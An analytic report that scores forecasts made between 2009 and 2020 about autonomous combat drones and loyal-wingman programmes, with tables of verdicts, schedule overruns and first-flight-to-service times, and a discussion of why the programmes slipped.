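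Several forecasters expected small drones to matter early. The 2015 letter used a quadcopter as its example. In January 2014, Scharre and Brimley warned on the website War on the Rocks that a single terrorist could field a swarm of "kamikaze" autonomous drones bought off the shelf. Scharre's *Unleash the Swarm* (2015) also discussed cheap, expendable systems. Human Rights Watch included the Harpy among its precursors, but gave more space to the X-47B and Taranis, neither of which led to an operational combat aircraft. Foreign Policy's article and Musk's tweet were both about fighters.

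Even the forecasters who were right about the size of the aircraft overestimated the software. Scharre described swarms that would coordinate their own actions, and Work and Brimley imagined one controller directing a whole group. In Ukraine, drones came into use in large numbers before such software did, and people still do most of the coordination, often with one operator for each drone.

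## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The forecasts looked ahead between thirteen months and several decades, and a few had no date, so this report judges them all by the same rules. It uses the deadline the forecaster wrote, so "by 2020" runs to the end of 2020, and allows a 30% margin before and after each date, as Fye's team did. It ignores hedges such as "could", as Kott and Perconti did. A forecast that an aircraft would be in service comes true when a unit that can use it in operations receives one. A forecast that something would fly, or that engineers could build it, requires only one flight or one working example.

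A forecast is met if the event happened within the margin, early if it happened before that, and late if after. It has failed if time ran out without the event, or if it wrongly described the present. It is still open if there is time left, and too vague if sensible people couldn't agree on what would settle it. The last column shows the verdict if a production order, rather than fielding, counts as the event.

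| Forecast | Deadline | Deciding event | Verdict in December 2026 | If an order counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Plan (2009): MQ-M aircraft that can act as basic wingmen | 2020 | A combat unit receives one | Failed | Late |
| *Losing Humanity* (2012): fully autonomous weapons | 2032–42 | Someone builds a weapon that can reliably choose human targets | Still open | Same |
| UCLASS plan (2013): 6 to 24 carrier drones | Fiscal 2020 | The Navy fields them | Failed | Same |
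| RPA Vector (2014): wingmen integrated with crewed aircraft | About 2029–34 | A combat unit flies them with its fighters | Still open | Met |
| Mabus (2015): the F-35 is the last crewed strike fighter | None | The Navy buys another, which proves him wrong | Still open, probably wrong | Same |
| Open letter (2015): autonomous weapons are feasible within years | July 2025 | Engineers can build a small one | Met | Same |
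| Pentagon roadmap (2018): armed wingman | 2029–42 | A combat unit receives one | Still open | Met |
| Boeing (2019): the MQ-28 flies | 2020 | First flight | Met | Same |
| Skyborg (2019): early version in use | 2023 | A combat unit receives the software | Failed | Late |
| Musk (February 2020): the fighter-jet era has passed | Already past | Air forces have stopped ordering crewed fighters | Failed | Same |
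| AFRL (June 2020): an autonomous aircraft fights a crewed fighter | July 2021 | A contest in the air | Late | Same |
| Russian officials (August 2020): Okhotnik deliveries | 2024 | A Russian unit receives one | Failed | Unclear |

No forecast was rated too vague, partly because the table supplies a test for Musk's. He never explained how anyone would know that the fighter-jet era had passed, and without that test his forecast would be rated too vague instead of failed. Other verdicts also depend on scoring choices. AFRL's contest counts as late only if safety pilots may sit in the autonomous aircraft. A strict scorer could object to that, or point out that GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* called the 2023 fight an "in-air dogfight simulation". The forecast in *Losing Humanity* was already true on publication if the Harpy counts. The Okhotnik forecast is still open if it is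 scored against the 2025 date officials gave in 2019 instead of the 2024 date they switched to a year later.

Four verdicts change if a production order is enough to fulfill a forecast. RPA Vector and the 2018 roadmap become hits. Their windows don't open until 2029, but the margin is 30% of ten or fifteen years, or three to four and a half years, so the Air Force's production contracts of June 2026 fall within it. The Flight Plan moves from failed to late if the new wingmen count as successors to the MQ-M, and Skyborg does too if the new software contracts count as its successors. With all four changes, there are four hits instead of two and three failures instead of five.

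Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, reported a similar effect. The figure rose from 76% to 89% when he asked only whether a prediction had pointed to a promising line of research that had made significant progress.

### Did nearer dates slip more?

The AFRL contest makes it tempting to say that short-range programme dates slipped most. Six forecasts had a date that has passed and an event that came after it or has not come at all:

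| Forecast | Time allowed | Overrun by December 2026 | Overrun as a share of time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRL contest | 13 months | 26 months | 200% |
| MQ-28 first flight | 22 months | 2 months | 9% |
| Okhotnik deliveries | 4.4 years | 1.9 years so far | 44% so far |
| Skyborg in use | 4.8 years | 2.9 years so far | 61% so far |
| UCLASS fielded | 7 years | 6.2 years; cancelled | 88%, with no end |
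| MQ-M in service | 11.6 years | 5.9 years; never ordered | 51%, with no end |

Measured by overrun as a share of the time allowed, the shortest forecast did worst and the second shortest did best, so short forecasts were not consistently more or less accurate. In years, UCLASS and the MQ-M have slipped most. The two shortest forecasts differed in how much work remained. Boeing was already developing its aircraft in February 2019 and needed only to fly it. AFRL needed a jet that software could fly, software that could fight, and enough confidence in both to put them near a human pilot.

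The cases also don't support a second claim, that the long official windows did better than the programme dates. One of the three planning documents, the Flight Plan, failed, and the other two haven't come due, so they can't be counted as successes yet. Those two are also easy to meet. With the 30% margin, the 2018 roadmap's armed wingman can arrive at any time from late 2025 to about 2050 and still count as a hit. Spreading confidence evenly over that period gives each year about a 4% chance, which is not much help to an air force deciding how many pilots to train.

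Still, if the Air Force fields its wingmen around 2030, as it plans, both documents will have predicted the date correctly, unlike the Flight Plan. Setting the date ten years later after the budget cuts was probably better than keeping it early to encourage Congress.

### Demonstrations and deliveries

The clearest difference is between forecasts that something would be demonstrated and forecasts that a military unit would receive it. Of the forecasts that came due, three were about demonstrations: the MQ-28's first flight, the open letter's feasible weapon, and the AFRL contest. All three happened, although the contest was more than two years late. The four forecasts of delivery to a military unit, for the MQ-M, UCLASS, Skyborg and the Okhotnik, did not come true.

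If the seven outcomes had nothing to do with the kind of event, a split this clean would occur by chance once in 35 times. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the two groups are easier to see once the results are known. Comparing forecasts within a single programme gives better evidence, because it removes many of the differences between forecasters, such as how honest they were and how much money they had. The War Zone reported in 2020 that Skyborg was due to demonstrate its "computer brain" in a wingman-type drone the following year. It did, but the date for putting the software into use passed without result. Boeing's MQ-28 first flew two months late, but its date for entering service has slipped by three or four years. The Okhotnik was dropping live weapons by 2021, but Russia has still not confirmed a delivery.

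A third claim is that software milestones came sooner than fleets, and in the United States they did. Software won a simulated dogfight in August 2020 and fought a real F-16 in September 2023, but no American combat unit has an autonomous wingman yet. This is partly true by definition, since air forces test things before they buy them. Forecasts about software missed in both directions. AFRL expected a live dogfight too soon, while Arthur Holland Michel expected one to take much longer than it did. The forecast American fielding dates that have passed were all too early. This agrees with Kott and Perconti's finding that people predicted information technology better than physical equipment.

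Forecast dates for software were not always reliable, though. In 2020 Janes reported a schedule in which one AI-flown aircraft would fight one opponent in early 2023, two would fight one that summer, and two would fight two by the end of 2024. The one-against-one fights took place about six months late, and in 2026 DARPA was still preparing to move from one AI-flown aircraft at a time to several.

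The order also did not hold everywhere. Turkey took delivery of the Kızılelma without a public contest like DARPA's, and armies in Ukraine used huge numbers of small drones before they had software to coordinate them. The claim applies mainly to the United States, which works on difficult software for years before committing to buy a fleet of aircraft.

It is harder to say whether one type of source forecast better than another. People with a project to run (the Navy, AFRL twice, Boeing and the Russian officials) made five of the forecasts, and one was met. The campaigners and AI researchers made two, and neither has been proved wrong. But the researchers were forecasting what somebody could build, while most of the officials were forecasting deliveries, and twelve cases are too few to separate a forecaster's skill from the difficulty of the question.

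### How little twelve cases can prove

Eight of the twelve forecasts have come due, and two of those eight (25%) came true. Even if the eight were a random sample of the decade's forecasts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 65%, which is too wide to show whether forecasting was very poor or fairly good.

These cases are not a random sample. Musk's and Mabus's remarks are remembered because they were bold, and UCLASS is well known because the X-47B's landing raised high hopes for it. A forecast in 2012 that no squadron would have robot wingmen by 2020 would have been correct, but so dull that hardly anyone would have printed it. If people are three times as likely to remember a failed forecast as a successful one, a collection with a 25% hit rate would come from a population in which half the forecasts were right. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the 25% should not be used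 as an estimate of the hit rate for all forecasts made in the decade.

The list also leaves out the sceptics. Mike Pietrucha's prediction of limited wingmen and General Holmes's date of 2025–27 have both proved fairly accurate, and including them would have made the forecasts look more accurate overall.

The twelve cases aren't independent either. The accuracy of the Flight Plan, RPA Vector, the 2018 roadmap and Skyborg depends largely on when the US Air Force decided to buy wingmen. If it had placed an order in 2018, we might judge all four differently. They are better counted as four groups' attempts to predict one event.

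### Forecasts that gave a number

None of the twelve forecasts includes a percentage (Mabus's "almost certainly" comes closest), so the forecasters' calibration can't be measured.

Filling in the missing probabilities doesn't solve this, because most of the result then comes from the scorer's guess. For the eight forecasts that have come due, counting the late one as a miss, the average Brier score is 0.75 if every forecaster was certain, 0.49 if they all meant 80%, and 0.31 if they all meant 60%. Lieutenant General Shanahan's doubt about the 2021 contest has the same problem. Defense Mirror's *USAF Combat Drone to be Pitted against Manned Jet* quoted him calling it "a bold, bold idea" that would "probably" be hard to do on time. That could mean a 40% chance of success, which would score 0.16, or a 10% chance, which would score 0.01.

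Forecasting websites collect numerical probabilities, and two of their questions come close to the subject, though both are still unresolved. One is *Will the United States Air Force integrate an autonomous, AI-controlled fighter jet*, with a 2040 deadline, on Manifold, where people bet play money. It opened after the X-62A's first AI flights, so it falls outside the decade. Its implied probability was about 61% at one point and 74% later.

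The Manifold question may be hard to settle. Its title refers to an "autonomous, AI-controlled fighter jet", but the rules refer to "fully autonomous" ones and require an official announcement. The Air Force calls its new wingmen fighters but describes them as semi-autonomous. If a squadron receives them in 2029, traders could argue for either answer, and some of the 26% probability on "no" may reflect doubt about the wording. Manifold also advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but that average covers every topic on the site and is weak evidence about one small market that may not resolve until 2041.

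Metaculus' *When will the USAF's Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD) fighter aircraft* is a forecasting question about when a crewed fighter, now called the F-47, will reach initial operational capability. The median answer from only five people was March 2031, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and April 2035. The forecast is useful here mainly for comparison with the Air Force's plan to have its wingmen in service a year or two before that median date.

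There may well be other such questions. But even with perfect records, two or three of them could not show whether forecasters in the 2010s were overconfident, because different people are answering them, later and with more evidence.

### From first flight to service

| Aircraft | First flight | Order | In service | First flight to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 (China) | November 2013 | Not known | Probably 2025 | About 12 years |
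| Valkyrie (United States) | March 2019 | Development contract only, January 2026 | After 2029, if the plan holds | More than 10 years |
| Okhotnik (Russia) | August 2019 | Not known | None confirmed | More than 7 years so far |
| MQ-28 (Australia) | February 2021 | February 2024 | Planned for 2028 | 7 to 8 years |
| Kızılelma (Turkey) | December 2022 | Not known | November 2026 | Just under 4 years |
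| FQ-42 and FQ-44 (United States) | August and October 2025 | June 2026 | Planned for the end of the decade | About 4 years |

Only the GJ-11 and the Kızılelma have gone from first flight to service, and their average of eight years is not representative of either. It also understates the wait because it leaves out Taranis and nEUROn, which flew more than thirteen years ago and never led to an aircraft in service.

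The American wingmen went from first flight to a production contract in eight to ten months. This looks quick partly because the count leaves out earlier development. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), General Atomics based its bid on an experimental drone, the XQ-67A, and Anduril got the Fury by buying the company that had developed it. The XQ-67A flew in February 2024. Counting from that flight, General Atomics took 28 months to reach a production contract. The starting point makes an even larger difference for the Navy's MQ-25. Its planned service date is more than nine years after the first flight of Boeing's T1 demonstrator, but less than three years after the first flight of an aircraft the Navy had ordered.

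Removing the pilot doesn't reliably shorten the time from first flight to service. The crewed F-22 took just over eight years from the first flight of a development aircraft in 1997 to initial operational capability in 2005, and the crewed F-35A took more than nine and a half, from 2006 to 2016. The Kızılelma was much quicker than either, although handing over three aircraft is a lower bar than initial operational capability. The GJ-11 was slower than both crewed fighters. The Navy's unarmed MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone took ten years, from 2013 to 2023.

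The GAO's averages include ships, satellites and missiles as well as aircraft, and they count from the start of a programme, usually years before anything flies. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 43 major programmes had taken an average of 132 months, or eleven years, to reach initial operational capability. Another 17 that had not yet reached it were expected to take 149 months. The only crewed fighter it cites as a success is the F-15EX, which reached full-rate production within five years. That aircraft is a new version of a jet that first flew in 1972, so its engineers faced far fewer unknowns.

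Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomous, Armed and Dangerous* (2024) reported that CCA's goal was initial operational capability "in as little as five years", less than half the GAO's average for major American weapons. But counting from March 2019, when AFRL asked industry for ideas about Skyborg, reaching service at the end of 2029 would take 129 months, almost exactly that average. Kott wrote that major programmes commonly take about two decades from concept to operational use. The Flight Plan described the loyal wingman in 2009, so twenty years would also lead to 2029. The match is partly luck, since the starting points are debatable, but a forecaster who knew nothing about drones and used the usual delay for American weapons would have done better than the people planning the drones.

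The GAO also found that eight programmes had postponed tests or production decisions that must come before service, and it questioned whether they could keep their planned service dates. This pattern resembles the Russian statements about the Okhotnik.

### Buyers who could not settle what they wanted

Changing requirements ended UCLASS. They also explain much of what happened to the Anglo-French drone, because the two governments came to want different aircraft. They may have hurt the MQ-X too, as planners kept adding features to it.

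The GAO makes nearly the opposite complaint about the Pentagon, that programmes fix their requirements before design begins and then spend years building something that may be obsolete on delivery. Both faults can exist together, because everyone has a reason to fight at the start over a specification that has to last for decades. The GAO wants programmes to begin with a "minimum viable product", the smallest version that meets users' needs, and improve it from there. The Navy planned roughly this for UCLASS, but it would have been a poor way to get a stealthy aircraft, because the shape is hard to change later. The approach suits CCA better, because the Air Force buys the software separately and plans several types of aircraft.

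A lack of money better explains what happened to the Flight Plan. Its planners had listed affordability as an assumption, and the Air Force dropped the MQ-X while defence budgets were falling. Funding shortages can also delay upgrades to aircraft that already work. The Navy delayed an improved version of the Triton by 18 months, and programme officials told the GAO that they had received less development money in fiscal 2024 than planned.

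CCA has not been short of money. Congress approved nearly $1.4 billion for its development in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ishara wrote in *Global Drone Wingman Programs Accelerate Toward Critical 2026 Milestones* that CCA would spend more in its first two years than six earlier projects together spent in a decade. The article gives no breakdown, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large would explain much of the difference between CCA and those projects. The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025) lists more development funding first among its three recommendations.

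Budgets, though, partly depend on what the services think they need. In 2012 the US Air Force had no problem that a robot wingman would obviously solve, but by the early 2020s it was worried about China. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* recounts that in September 2021 General Mark Kelly, who commanded the Air Force's fighters, said that analysis "unambiguously" showed the existing fighter fleet would not succeed in plausible conflicts over Taiwan. Buying cheap extra aircraft was one way to address this.

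It is hard to find a case in which pilots delayed an aircraft to protect their jobs, as some critics claim. The Air Force, which fighter pilots have often led, bought Reapers for years and then ordered collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). Pilot culture may have had more effect on what kind of aircraft the service bought than on when it bought them. An Air Force report to Congress, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes CCAs as adding to crewed fighters, not replacing them. Pilots can support that approach without putting their jobs at risk, but many engineers would also recommend it, so the report's wording doesn't prove that culture had much effect.

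### Technology, testing and permission

The MQ-25 comes closest to testing whether autonomy caused the delays. It carries no weapons and needs no tactical software, yet it is about five years late. Officials told the GAO that the delay came from trouble building the first test aircraft, including wire testing and vibration monitoring, and from getting parts approved. A strike at Boeing in 2025 added an estimated seven months to work on the test aircraft. Software accounts for just over 1% of the programme's cost. Ordinary aircraft problems can therefore delay a programme by several years before autonomy causes any trouble.

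Immature technology is the explanation that best fits Skyborg and the AFRL contest. Both kept some form of funding and somebody still wanted the result, but the software needed more time. Immature technology is common in quick programmes, although the F-15EX started with mature technology. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on a Pentagon fast track for prototypes and rapid fielding started with technologies that the GAO classed as immature, which roughly means that nobody had shown a prototype working in realistic conditions.

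The twelve cases probably make technology look less important than it was. A programme that loses its funding in its third year never reaches the tests that would have exposed the limits of its software. The Navy cancelled UCLASS before anyone had to prove that a drone could find a mobile missile launcher by itself, so the records contain a dispute about requirements and nothing about autonomy. DARPA needed three years after its simulated dogfights to make software safe enough for a real dogfight. If the Air Force had kept the MQ-M, a basic wingman that flew in formation and carried a jammer might have been possible by 2020, but one that chose its own tactics very likely would not.

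Testing has caused less delay than it might have because so few of these aircraft got that far. Others may have problems like the Triton's when they reach testing. The Navy expected operational testing of the Triton's latest version to end in May 2026, eight months later than the GAO had reported a year before, partly because engineers had to correct the software. The Pentagon's inspector general also found in 2025 that the Navy had deployed Tritons with unresolved technical problems. The MQ-25 will not complete its cybersecurity tests until October 2028, well after production has begun.

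CCA carries a similar risk because its airframes are in production before the Air Force has chosen the main supplier of their mission software. In June 2026 the GAO cited the Army's augmented-reality headset as a warning about equipment that never becomes usable. After eight years, three efforts and nearly 10,000 units, soldiers still could not use it in operations. The CCA wingmen are much further along, having flown and fired missiles, but neither missile test required the software to defeat an enemy's tactics.

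Law and policy explain the least about how the forecasts turned out. None failed because of a legal or treaty restriction, and the Pentagon's 2012 directive places no special restriction on a wingman that needs human permission to fire. Law and policy matter more for the forecasts that are still unresolved. *Not today, but soon*, published in an Australian think tank's The Strategist, predicts lasting differences in how much autonomy operational wingmen will be allowed. If so, two air forces could fly equally capable aircraft, but only one would count as having the fully autonomous weapon that *Losing Humanity* predicted.
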